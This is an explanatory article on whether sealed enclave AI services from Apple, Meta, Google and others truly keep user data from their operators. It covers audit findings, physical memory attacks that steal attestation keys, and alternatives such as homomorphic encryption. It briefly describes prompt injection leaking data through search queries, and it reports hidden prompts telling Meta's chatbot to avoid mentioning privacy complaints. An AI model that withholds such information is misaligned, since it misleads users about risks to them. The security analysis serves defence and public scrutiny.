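The new arrangement could be better than the old one in one respect, because Apple no longer vouches for the whole machine by itself. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation has to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. But Joan now depends on more companies, and *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) notes that each brings its own firmware and supply chain. A company that holds the machines can also attack the hardware directly, which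 is now a risk with Google as well as Apple.

Although the same requirements applied to the Google servers, they did not offer the same protection from the first day. Apple wrote in June that they would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Someone who uses the service in December can't tell from that announcement whether every protection is in place. Apple also planned an updated security guide and said it would give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, which would be a clear improvement on simulating them on a Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked the right questions for Joan: whether users can find out where a particular request was processed, and whether the original guarantees hold unchanged for every vendor.

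Other companies' apps can now use PCC too. *Private Cloud Computeとは* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for developers, explains how, and notes that access is free under certain conditions, such as having fewer than two million downloads. If Joan used a seizure diary built this way, Apple's promise would cover the processing on PCC's servers, but it would not stop the diary's developer from keeping a copy of her data.

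### Knowing which program ran is not knowing what it did

The phone's decision to trust a server can be written as a short rule. Let B be the program on the server, m(B) its measurement and L the set of measurements in the log:

accept B if the attestation of m(B) is valid and m(B) ∈ L

The rule does not depend on what B does with Joan's email. The computer scientists Haldar, Chandra and Franz, whom Husain and Nguyen quote, recognized this limit in 2004. They wrote that cryptography is good at certifying entities but "not suitable for certifying behavior".

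Husain and Nguyen demonstrated the gap with two small programs on their own servers, which imitated PCC's attestation and log. Both programs resized a photograph and sent it back, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a training calculation. For 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned pictures that were identical byte for byte. From the data the second program kept, the researchers reconstructed a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost perfectly. When they removed that program from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working.

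The experiment doesn't show that Apple does anything of the kind, and Husain and Nguyen say so. It also leaves out PCC's main defence, because nobody in the test read the programs. On the real system, a logged program that kept such data would eventually be available to every researcher with a Mac, and the data would have to leave a server that restricts what can be sent out. The result is best read as a limit on what Joan's phone can establish by itself. The phone can make sure that she gets the program the researchers examined, but it relies on them to determine whether that program is safe.

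Husain and Nguyen argue that a review has to include the model's weights, the settings and every route by which data can leave, as well as the ordinary code. Weights are particularly hard to review because they can make a program behave differently for certain inputs without any visible instruction to do so. Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the program only temporary memory, and blocking storage and outgoing connections unless an independent auditor has approved them. That would make the review easier, because a program that can't store or send anything has few ways to disclose Joan's information, whatever its weights contain.

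They were writing about Apple Reference Image, a feature from September 2026 that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. PCC has to process the raw photograph to do this. According to Husain and Nguyen's summary of the feature's privacy notice, Apple can't access the raw photograph, but PCC sends Apple the sensor's identifiers and some information about the photograph. PCC's general promise therefore doesn't establish what Apple receives from a particular feature.

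Cohere plans to release the source code of its serving software, which would make this kind of inspection easier for customers of Model Vault, its service for running models on encrypted data. This would go further than Apple, which has published only selected source code. An auditor could look for the lines that write a log or open a connection, instead of reconstructing them from machine code. Cohere would still need to make its builds reproducible, and customers can't inspect the source code until Cohere releases it.

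### Proof of a correct answer does not prove secrecy

Some techniques promise a different kind of proof, that a particular model produced a particular answer. For example, the proof would establish that the advertised model produced the summary from Joan's email. This is useful because a company could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model. Dittmar and colleagues had to repeat selected questions to judge whether Apple's model had stayed the same between December 2025 and March 2026, and such a proof would have given them a firmer answer.

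But the equation is still true if the operator saves a copy of x. The two programs in Husain and Nguyen's experiment produced the same correct picture from the same photograph, and one of them kept a recoverable copy. A perfect proof of correct processing would have been valid for both.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The name is easy to misunderstand because the data stay hidden from the person who checks the proof, not from the one who produces it. If Apple produced the proof and Joan checked it, Apple's server would still need her email to do the calculation. Joan would gain no secrecy, because the proof would hide the email only from her, and she already has it.

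A server that keeps Joan's email secret could still run a worse model than the one she was promised, or give her a wrong summary of her new dose.

To hide the email from the server itself, the operator would need a different method, such as secure multiparty computation, which divides the work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole input unless they pool their shares. Husain and Nguyen expect it to add substantial computation and delay even for developing a single large photograph.

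## Meta's Incognito Chat and what its auditors examined

A phone can check which program a server is running, but someone still has to read that program to know what it does. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, hired two security companies to examine the software behind its sealed AI service. It gave them source code that the public can't see and let them publish their findings, including several serious flaws.

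### The promise and where it stops

WhatsApp encrypts messages from phone to phone, so Meta could not offer AI summaries of them without processing text it had promised not to read. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, enclave servers that run AI models on messages a user chooses to share with them. The first uses were summarizing unread messages and suggesting how to word new ones. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, makes the central claim that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

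Meta launched Incognito Chat, a chatbot that runs on this system, on 13 May 2026. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta promises that the servers process conversations in an environment "that even Meta can't see", and that the conversations disappear by default. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared Incognito Chat to end-to-end encryption and called it the first major AI product that stores no log of conversations on servers. It handled only text at launch, Jungco reported in *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (2026).

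The promise doesn't cover ordinary chats with Meta AI, the company's standard assistant. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reported that Meta could read what users told that assistant before the launch. If Joan asks about her epilepsy in an ordinary chat, the sealed servers don't protect her question.

Web search is a second gap. When the model in the enclave needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. For example, if Joan asks whether she may drive while her dose is changing, the query might be "driving rules epilepsy medicine change Ohio". Meta does not attach her identity to the query, and it allows at most five queries per question, each up to 100 characters. Those 500 characters are still enough to identify someone if the model includes an employer or an unusual job. The model is supposed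 to include only what the search needs, but in tests, assistants with memory often shared more than a task required. Joan can turn web search off, and the app shows her each query after the model has sent it.

The third gap is the WhatsApp app. Meta writes it, and it handles Joan's text before the text is encrypted. On request, WhatsApp can produce a report of what the phone sent to Private Processing and which software received it. This feature is off by default, and the report comes from the same app Joan would be checking.

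A user can also send the system other people's messages. If Joan's brother asks for a summary of the family group chat, her message about a seizure goes to the server with her display name. She can prevent this with WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting. Such features are becoming more common. *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (Sobotka, 2026) described a test of Side Chat, which lets a user consult Meta AI about a particular conversation.

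### Whom the design is meant to keep out

A threat model is a list of the attackers that a system should withstand. Meta's has three: insiders with access to its infrastructure, suppliers with access to some component, and users who target other users. The promise is custodial because the list includes insiders. Meta excludes attacks that would require its hardware vendors' cooperation.

The threat model's entry on prompt injection seems out of date. In prompt injection, someone plants text that hijacks a model's behavior, for instance in a message the model will later summarize. Meta argues that Private Processing features share no data with anyone else, so a hijacked model has nowhere to send it. But the same white paper describes search queries that leave the enclave, and Meta limits their number partly because of prompt injection.

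The exchange between phone and server closely resembles Apple's, but the two systems differ mainly in who supplies the parts. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, while Apple's original design relied on its own chips. Fastly runs the relay that hides Meta users' internet addresses. Cloudflare keeps Meta's transparency log, while Apple keeps its own. This gives an outside company a chance to notice a suspicious release from Meta, but Meta's log is technically weaker than Apple's.

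### Two audits of the summary feature

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported the review by the security company NCC Group. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported the review by Trail of Bits.

| | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) |
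|---|---|---|
| When | First half of 2025 | February 2025, with checks of the fixes in April and May |
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on the fixes |
| Findings | 21 | 28 |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 0 | 4 |
| Not fixed, or accepted as a risk | 5 | 8 |

Both teams worked mainly from source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the parts of the iPhone and Android apps that use the service, the server software and the instructions given to the models, and ran some tests in Meta's development environments. They judged the system against seven assurances Meta had specified, including that the service keeps nothing and that nobody can single out one user. Hess and colleagues also had access to working enclave machines. They assumed the attackers were Meta employees with physical access to the servers, which is the right assumption for testing this promise.

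Neither team examined the internal systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia. Hess and colleagues attempted no physical attacks. They also did not review the filter that decides which log entries may leave an enclave, because Meta had only proposed it at that stage. The NCC Group review did include logging.

The audits also covered only one feature, message summarization, and took place before Incognito Chat existed. Incognito Chat runs on the same foundation, so much of the work on enclaves and attestation still applies, but a chatbot that can search the web can disclose data in ways a summarizer cannot.

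### What the auditors found

Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 findings as high severity. In one of these, the enclave loaded settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint. Trail of Bits explained that a malicious insider could have used the settings to make the enclave run extra code, which might have copied every message to another server. Joan's phone would still have received a valid attestation, because the fingerprint covered only the original program. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

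Another flaw was that the server's signed attestation contained nothing specific to the connection. An attacker who had broken into one enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to pose as a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by having the phone send a random number that the hardware must include in the attestation it signs.

Both teams found a way for Meta to get around the relay. Phones need an encryption key to send requests through it, and they got that key from Meta. If Meta had given Joan a key that nobody else had, it could have recognized her requests even with her internet address hidden. Phones now get the key from Fastly, which closes the gap as long as Fastly does not help Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta and none with WhatsApp's users. The team thinks the two companies ultimately stay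 honest because getting caught would damage their reputations.

heise online's *Writing Help* added the two lists together and counted 49 vulnerabilities. There are fewer distinct problems than that, because the lists overlap. Both teams also found, for example, that phones accepted a server's own word about which security updates it had installed. But most of the findings in each report have no obvious counterpart in the other. The teams worked at slightly different times and divided their attention differently, which explains some of this. Still, if two expert teams with the source code each missed much of what the other found, a third team would probably have found more.

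### What Meta left open

Meta only partly fixed two of the high-severity problems. The first is that an attestation proves a genuine AMD chip produced it, but not that the chip is in one of Meta's data centers. Meta now publishes identifiers for the chips it uses, which would help outsiders spot one that is publicly known to be compromised, but outsiders still can't confirm that the listed chips are sound. This weakness matters mostly for attacks on the hardware itself.

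The second is that the builds are not reproducible, so other researchers, who receive only the finished programs, can't be certain that these match the source code the auditors read. Meta has improved its internal checks and based more of the system on open-source software, and it says it is working towards reproducible builds.

The eight problems Meta left unresolved are of low or informational severity. For example, the phone app might log sensitive data connected with a request, and someone who records encrypted traffic now might be able to decrypt it with a future quantum computer. Meta gave a reason for leaving each problem unresolved, and most of the reasons are plausible. In the quantum case, it is already working on quantum-resistant encryption. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, but this is true only if a written explanation for leaving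 a problem in place counts as addressing it.

The overall verdicts were favorable. Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see user data while the servers processed it, or that the servers kept it afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered the service close to "the leading edge of what is currently possible" and thought they had enough access to reach high confidence. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to implementation and deployment, and concluded that enclaves can support private AI features if developers get the details right.

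That conclusion seems fair, but it is also a reason for caution about later versions. Meta designed this system to resist its own staff, and one team still found eight serious flaws in a month. What Meta has added since then probably contains some too.

### Google's version

NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. The system, which Google announced that November, runs Gemini models on sealed servers for features on Pixel phones. The reviewers found that the timing of traffic through Google's relay could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because the relay mixes traffic from many users. The reviewers also found three flaws in the attestation system. The main risk was that an attacker could use them to disrupt the service.

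They generally concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless the organization as a whole decided to expose it. That exception is crucial to a promise that an AI cannot disclose personal profiles to its operator, because a design that stops a rogue engineer but not a decision by senior management protects the profiles from only part of the operator.

NCC Group's verdict on Meta includes a milder form of the same exception. Users must trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to put malicious behavior into the parts that are not open source, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. The outside companies make it harder for Meta's management to secretly ship a harmful release, since the release would need an entry in Cloudflare's log. It is still possible, because Cloudflare signs a program's fingerprint without judging what the program does.

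### An audit in a world of weekly releases

Meta replaces the basic software image of its enclaves about once a week. At that rate, it would have released more than 60 versions between the end of Trail of Bits' main review and the launch of Incognito Chat. The audits are still good evidence about the basic design and the skill and seriousness of its builders, but they can't establish what the current version does.

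Some of the changes affect points on which the auditors relied:

- In the version they examined, all requests passed through Fastly's relay. According to Meta's current white paper, the relay still handles the selection of a server, but some features then send their traffic directly, which may show Meta the user's internet address. Meta limits the risk by choosing servers at random from a pool of a minimum size.
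- Bakos Lang and colleagues considered the traffic between graphics chips safe because each model ran on a single chip. They warned that a version using several might be open to attack by someone with physical access. Some uses now need several chips, and the links between them are unencrypted on the current hardware.
- The summary service sent nothing to search engines.

These may all be reasonable engineering choices. Somebody would have to review them again to find out.

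The transparency log is supposed to cover the time between audits. Before Meta deploys a new image, it archives a copy for researchers and sends the fingerprint to Cloudflare, which signs and dates it. Joan's phone refuses any image without a recent signature. At the time of the audit, signatures on enclave images expired after three weeks, so Meta could not keep running an old version with known flaws indefinitely. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours. Because Meta logs the main components separately, researchers who have studied one version can concentrate on what changed in the next. This is much cheaper than a new audit every week, but it works only if researchers get the software promptly and read it.

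Meta gives the software to "eligible researchers" but may delay this when a release contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet made public. The delay is typically up to 90 days, long enough for about 13 weekly releases. As with Apple, users could therefore rely on a release that no outsider had yet read, and Meta's might expire before outsiders were allowed to examine it. The delay has a sound reason, since publishing a fix early would show attackers the flaw. Hess and colleagues proposed a sensible compromise in which Meta would commit to a maximum delay and, if it could not publish in time, pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and report publicly. Meta's white paper doesn't include such a reviewer.

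The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Unlike Apple's log, it does not combine its entries into one final value, and Meta calls it "a simple log maintained by a third party". Signatures are numbered in sequence, so a missing number would look suspicious, but outsiders have no mathematical proof that Cloudflare has shown everyone the same record. Trail of Bits listed this among its informational findings. Meta replied that two companies would have to cooperate to exploit this weakness, and that Meta plans to add cryptographic checks.

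### The parts that stay private

Meta keeps its models' weights and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. The log records only their fingerprints, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but not what it contains. Meta defends this by saying that these files contain no code. It has also adopted a storage format for weights that can't carry hidden programs.

This rules out the most direct attack, but a prompt can still affect privacy because it influences which searches the model makes. If Meta changed the prompt to encourage longer, more specific queries, it would receive more of what Joan says in readable form, even though every program in the enclave stayed the same. Researchers would see only a new fingerprint, while Joan would be more likely to notice the change because her app displays the queries.

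System prompts also affect what an assistant tells people about the service itself. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on such instructions in October. These instructions would not expose anyone's messages, but a user who asks the assistant whether it is safe to confide in might get an incomplete answer. The NCC Group team read the prompts for the summary service and found them fit for their purpose, so Meta can evidently show such material to outsiders without publishing it, and could do the same with each new prompt.

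Meta and its auditors could also make it easier to connect an audit to the service people use. An auditor could publish the fingerprint of the release it examined, and Joan could compare it with the fingerprint in her phone's transparency report. At present the two would almost certainly differ, but she would at least learn how much unaudited change she is accepting.

### If Incognito Chat began to remember

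Incognito Chat's promise is simpler than that of a service that holds a profile, because the server keeps no conversations. Joan's phone resends the whole exchange with each new question. Meta has also turned off a cache that would normally let a model reuse earlier calculations, so an attacker who broke into an enclave on Friday would not find Monday's chats there.

But a service that saves no history is less useful. Joan has to explain her epilepsy again in every new conversation, and the assistant can't notice that her seizures have become more frequent since the spring. If Meta saved histories, the strength of its promise would depend on where it stored them and who held the key.

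The safest place to keep Joan's history would be her phone. The server could stay as it is, and the phone would send only the relevant parts of the history with each question. Meta would be no more able to read those parts than it is now. However, anyone who unlocked the phone could read the history, and Joan would lose it if she lost the phone and had no backup.

Meta could instead store the history on its own servers, encrypted with a key held on Joan's phone, much as Proton does with saved conversations. But the enclave would have to decrypt the history to use it, so a faulty release could expose far more conversations. If Joan has one conversation a day and a release leaks everything it handles for three weeks, the present design exposes 21 conversations. The same release would also expose about 730 earlier conversations on its first day if the enclave decrypted two years of her history.

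A third option is to let the enclaves hold the key, so the assistant could work for Joan while her phone is off. Each week's new software would then need permission to open what earlier versions had saved. If Meta alone could grant that permission, it could give the key to any program it chose, and the promise would again depend on an access policy. To prevent this, someone other than Meta, or Joan's phone after checking the log, would have to approve each new version.

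Saved history would also make deletion harder to verify. The auditors could confirm from the code that the server stored no messages, so it had nothing to erase. With a stored history, they would have to trace every copy and backup. If the only key were on Joan's phone, she could make all the copies unreadable by destroying the key, provided that no enclave had kept it after use.

Meta may be considering letting its Muse assistant access users' encrypted WhatsApp chats. Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज?* described unreleased code, shared by a tipster, that would allow this after the user had set a security PIN. The code may never become a product, and the report doesn't establish where the key would be kept. If the PIN had six digits, a computer could quickly try all million possible values, so the chat history would be safe from Meta only if hardware that Meta could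 not reset limited the number of guesses.

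## When the operator has the hardware in its hands

Trail of Bits did not try physical attacks on Meta's servers. In 2025, university researchers tried them on the kinds of processor that sealed AI services use, and published three that got past the enclave. Enclaves protect much less well against someone who can open the server than against an administrator who controls only the software, and an operator with its own data centers employs people who can open the servers.

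### Three attacks on the memory

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all target the connection between a processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but on current servers the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. Someone who attaches a device to the connection can exploit this repetition.

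Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that WireTap recovered cryptographic keys from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's enclaves, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affects all systems with DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. TEE.fail extended the results to DDR5, the current generation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors.

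| Attack | Memory | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD processors with SEV-SNP enclaves | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC (Zen 5) | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |

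The equipment was cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their setup from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000. Schneier notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. That requirement would hinder a burglar, but an operator already has such control.

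With Intel's attestation broken, the researchers could pass Nvidia's check without extracting anything from its graphics chips. They could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and run graphics-chip workloads with no protection. One of the applications they compromised this way was a front end for a language model.

The attacks did less damage on AMD's chips. Intel's enclaves keep their attestation key in main memory, where these attacks can reach it. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues took keys belonging to a program inside the enclave, but not the chip's own attestation key. That is somewhat reassuring for users of Meta's service, which runs on AMD processors. But in May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors, without anyone having to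 open the case.

### What a stolen attestation key can do

Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, spreads requests evenly among them and attaches a device to one. The operator can then read roughly one request in 10,000 for as long as the device stays in place.

A stolen attestation key removes that limit. Chuang and colleagues used theirs to sign statements for software running outside any enclave. An operator with such a key could set up an ordinary server that records everything and pass it off to Joan's phone as a sealed machine running the approved release. The phone would find the measurement in the transparency log and encrypt Joan's question to that server. Audits, published source code and reproducible builds would not help, because the forged statement would name the program the auditors had approved.

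Someone with no connection to the operator could take a key from a server at home and use it to impersonate one of the operator's machines, unless the operator's app accepts only particular chips.

Such a forgery can leave a trace because Intel certifies each key for one chip, and the chip's identifier appears in the evidence that comes with the attestation. If millions of users compared this evidence and found that the same chip had answered all their phones, they would have good reason to be suspicious. A single phone could not detect this pattern. The chipmaker can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but revocation can be slow. A timeline from Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments were fully up to date.

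Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose enclaves all share one master key. They obtained the key to the whole network by opening a single machine, without needing to forge an attestation. An AI service would have the same weakness if its enclaves shared a key to users' saved histories. Someone who opened one server could decrypt every stored profile they could copy, including those of people whose requests had never reached that server.

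### The chipmakers' answer

Intel and AMD both replied that their threat models exclude physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel (2025) declined to list the two earlier attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities, noting that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It added that an integrity feature on its newer processors can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

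This position is consistent. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which made them resistant to this class of attack. However, they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for a large language model, while the server version can protect a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so these attacks will probably remain possible until data centers replace their machines with ones of a different design. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum for blockchain developers who rely on enclaves, goes further and puts "attacks" in quotation marks, on the ground that the products' security model never included physical access.

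That defence works for a bank that rents an enclave in someone else's data center, because the bank fears a rogue administrator or another tenant and trusts the data center's owner to guard the machines. But the owner may be the party Joan wants to keep out. Chuang and colleagues criticize this mismatch between hardware that relies on the operator for physical security and the many services that use it so that nobody has to trust the operator.

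Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the phone encrypts each request with a key "that Meta and WhatsApp cannot access". The server that can use this key is in a data center that Meta controls, and the maker of its processor does not promise to protect the server from people with physical access to it. Read strictly, the promise therefore has two parts: Meta's software gives its staff no way to get the key, and Meta will not attack its own hardware. Outsiders can partly check the first part, but the second is an access policy, backed only by Meta's word and its internal rules.

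A determined owner could attack its own servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, so "cannot" is too strong a word. None of this suggests that Meta or any other AI company has done so, and a company would risk a great deal by trying.

### Checking the supply chain and the location

Apple inspects its servers in the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. These inspections can catch a device that someone added at the factory or in transit. They protect less against the owner, who could attach a device after the inspectors leave. Inspectors also cannot easily tell whether the chip itself is sound. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves.

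Other remedies try to close the gap that Trail of Bits found in Meta's attestations, which don't show where a machine stands. Sakurai compares several ways to add this information, including Sakurai's own, TEE Anchor:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's endorsement keys for cloud providers | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD chips only; meant for cloud companies |
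| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a real or virtual security chip | About 300–550 milliseconds for the security chip's statement; that chip can have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations | Costly checks, such as witnessing the machine in person, and a majority vote |
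| TEE Anchor | Any organization that runs the machine | Depends on that organization's physical security |

TEE Anchor is the simplest of these. An organization signs a certificate for the identifier of each chip it owns, and the user's device checks that the chip in the attestation is one of them. In tests, this added about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a hobbyist's server would no longer work, because its chip would not be on the organization's list.

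But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. If Meta signed the certificates, Joan would know for certain that her question had gone to a server in Meta's custody, but that custody is the source of the risk she cares about. Any scheme in which the owner vouches for itself has the same problem. The Proof of Cloud Alliance fits her problem better because outsiders take part. The reliability of its registry still depends on what those outsiders saw when they checked the machine, and on whether its tamper-evident radio tags would reveal a later intrusion.

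### Separating the owner from the service

An operator can also run its service on someone else's machines. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), who designed Data Center Execution Assurance, argue for this in *Proof of Cloud*. They treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because they assume a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its customers' machines than it could gain. Their proof would let a user confirm that an AI company's enclave runs in that cloud, which at present only the AI company knows.

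Running the AI on another company's hardware is probably the most useful way to strengthen a promise that it can't disclose profiles to its operators. The AI company writes the software but can't enter the building to open the machines, and the cloud company that can has little interest in Joan's epilepsy. Cohere's service and the part of Apple's that runs on Google's servers are both set up roughly this way.

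This arrangement shifts the trust to the cloud company, though, which could read the data by physical attack without any help from the AI company. If the operator is defined to include anyone who controls its machines, the cloud company is one of the parties to be kept out. The two companies could also cooperate. They have a contract with each other and usually none with Joan, and a government could put pressure on both. It is even harder to assume that the cloud company is disinterested when it develops competing AI models.

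### Hiding which server handles which user

If an operator can't steer Joan's request to a particular server, a device on one machine is a poor way to spy on her. Apple's relay serves this purpose. With 10,000 servers, one of them compromised, and each request going to a random server, the chance that at least one of n requests reaches the compromised machine is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 requests this is about 9.5%. If the service keeps no history, the attacker would then most likely get only one question. If each request also loaded Joan's full profile, the attacker would have the same 9.5% chance of getting everything the service knows about her. Random routing therefore gives users less protection when a service stores their profiles than when it keeps no history.

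It also does not protect the users as a group. If the service handles ten million requests a day, the compromised server receives about a thousand of them, which is useful to an operator that wants a sample of conversations from any users. The calculation also holds only if the other 9,999 servers are genuine. With a stolen attestation key, the operator could add any number of fake servers, unless phones or outside observers checked the chips' identifiers.

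### The argument that enclaves are the wrong foundation

In a September 2026 article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski question whether enclaves solve the privacy problem when a company's server does the computing. They note that end-to-end encryption protects messages from the company carrying them, but nothing can guarantee what happens after a message reaches someone's phone. AI features blur the boundary between the two. Features that run entirely on the phone concern them less. They conclude in the title that secure messaging and AI "remain in conflict" despite the promise of enclaves.

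A technologist who publishes as dkg reached a similar conclusion about Meta's system in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. In the blog post *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which summarizes the article, dkg writes that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. Someone who wants AI in a private conversation should run it on their own device.

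The physical attacks support this argument. If a key never leaves Joan's phone, it makes no difference who owns the server that carries her message, but an enclave has to hold a usable key in a machine that somebody else controls. Running the model on the phone avoids this problem, but the model has to be smaller.

How far the argument applies depends on the alternative. A messaging app without AI already keeps Joan's conversations from the company, so adding an enclave can only weaken that protection. But if she is going to ask a large chatbot about her medicine anyway, an enclave is better than the realistic alternative, an ordinary server where staff can open her chat. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, defends Meta's design partly on these grounds. People who don't feel safe asking an assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and Barczentewicz thinks legal protection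 for such conversations needs a credible technical basis as well as a provider's promise.

Defenders of enclaves can also reply that the hardware makes snooping harder and more visible. The first claim holds even at these prices, because buying the equipment was never the main obstacle. On an ordinary server, one engineer with the right permissions can look up Joan's chats in seconds. To attack an enclave, someone has to enter a guarded building, tamper with a machine and alter its operating system without colleagues asking why. A curious employee would rarely manage that, but senior management could make it routine by ordering it.

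The log can help outsiders find a back door in the software, but a device attached to the memory leaves the measurement unchanged and creates no log entry. Only people inside the company are likely to see the device, so the public would depend on one of them to speak up.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with Joan's data. Her phone encrypts the question with a key that it never sends, the server calculates with the ciphertext, and the phone decrypts the answer. If E stands for encryption and D for decryption, the server has special operations ⊞ and ⊠ such that

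D(E(a) ⊞ E(b)) = a + b and D(E(a) ⊠ E(b)) = a × b

A language model's work consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server can run one on encrypted numbers without learning what they are. Someone who attached a device to the server's memory would collect data that was encrypted before it arrived. They would gain nothing by stealing an attestation key, because the secrecy would not depend on which program was running.

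The obstacle to using homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation. A model with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token it writes, and each one takes far longer on encrypted numbers. Steps other than addition and multiplication need approximations or extra work. Schneier counts homomorphic encryption among the "expensive, esoteric techniques", and Gloria Z finds that researchers seem to agree that enclaves are the more practical way to run a model privately.

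Belfort Labs released a chatbot based on this kind of encryption in November 2026. Whether such a system could replace an enclave depends on the size of its model and the time it takes per token. A 300-token answer takes 15 seconds at 20 tokens a second, but 50 minutes at ten seconds a token. Developers can shorten the wait by choosing a smaller model, but that model may be too weak to answer Joan's question about epilepsy medicine correctly.

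Some gaps would remain even at full speed. Joan would need a separate proof that the promised model had answered, and Gloria Z notes that zero-knowledge proofs of this kind slow a model by several orders of magnitude. The operator would still see when she asked and roughly how much she wrote. As with Incognito Chat, web searches would go out in readable form, and the operator would normally write the app that encrypts her question.

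## Services that are sealed but still report to the operator

A company that can't read its users' conversations can't see when someone is using its model to plan a break-in, or find out why the model gave a patient bad advice. Several companies are therefore building services that keep conversations from their staff but still send reports. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse-monitoring systems, hardware makers and network operators among the things that users of sealed services still have to trust.

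Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that it can improve both safety and privacy because software can guard against misuse without routine human access to chats. Whether a particular service does both depends on what its reports contain and who receives them.

### Zero Data Retention and its blind spot

Under Zero Data Retention, an option for eligible API customers, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff can't review this content.

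"Zero" applies to the content, but not necessarily to conclusions drawn from it. Anthropic offers some business customers a similar arrangement but keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of risk. If a classifier flagged one of Joan's messages as a sign of self-harm, Anthropic would keep the flag after discarding the message.

These classifiers used to judge each exchange separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, explained the weakness at a briefing covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A user might ask about a flaw in a company's software, then in a later conversation ask about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to a cyberattack. A system needs access to the first conversation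 during the second to notice the connection.

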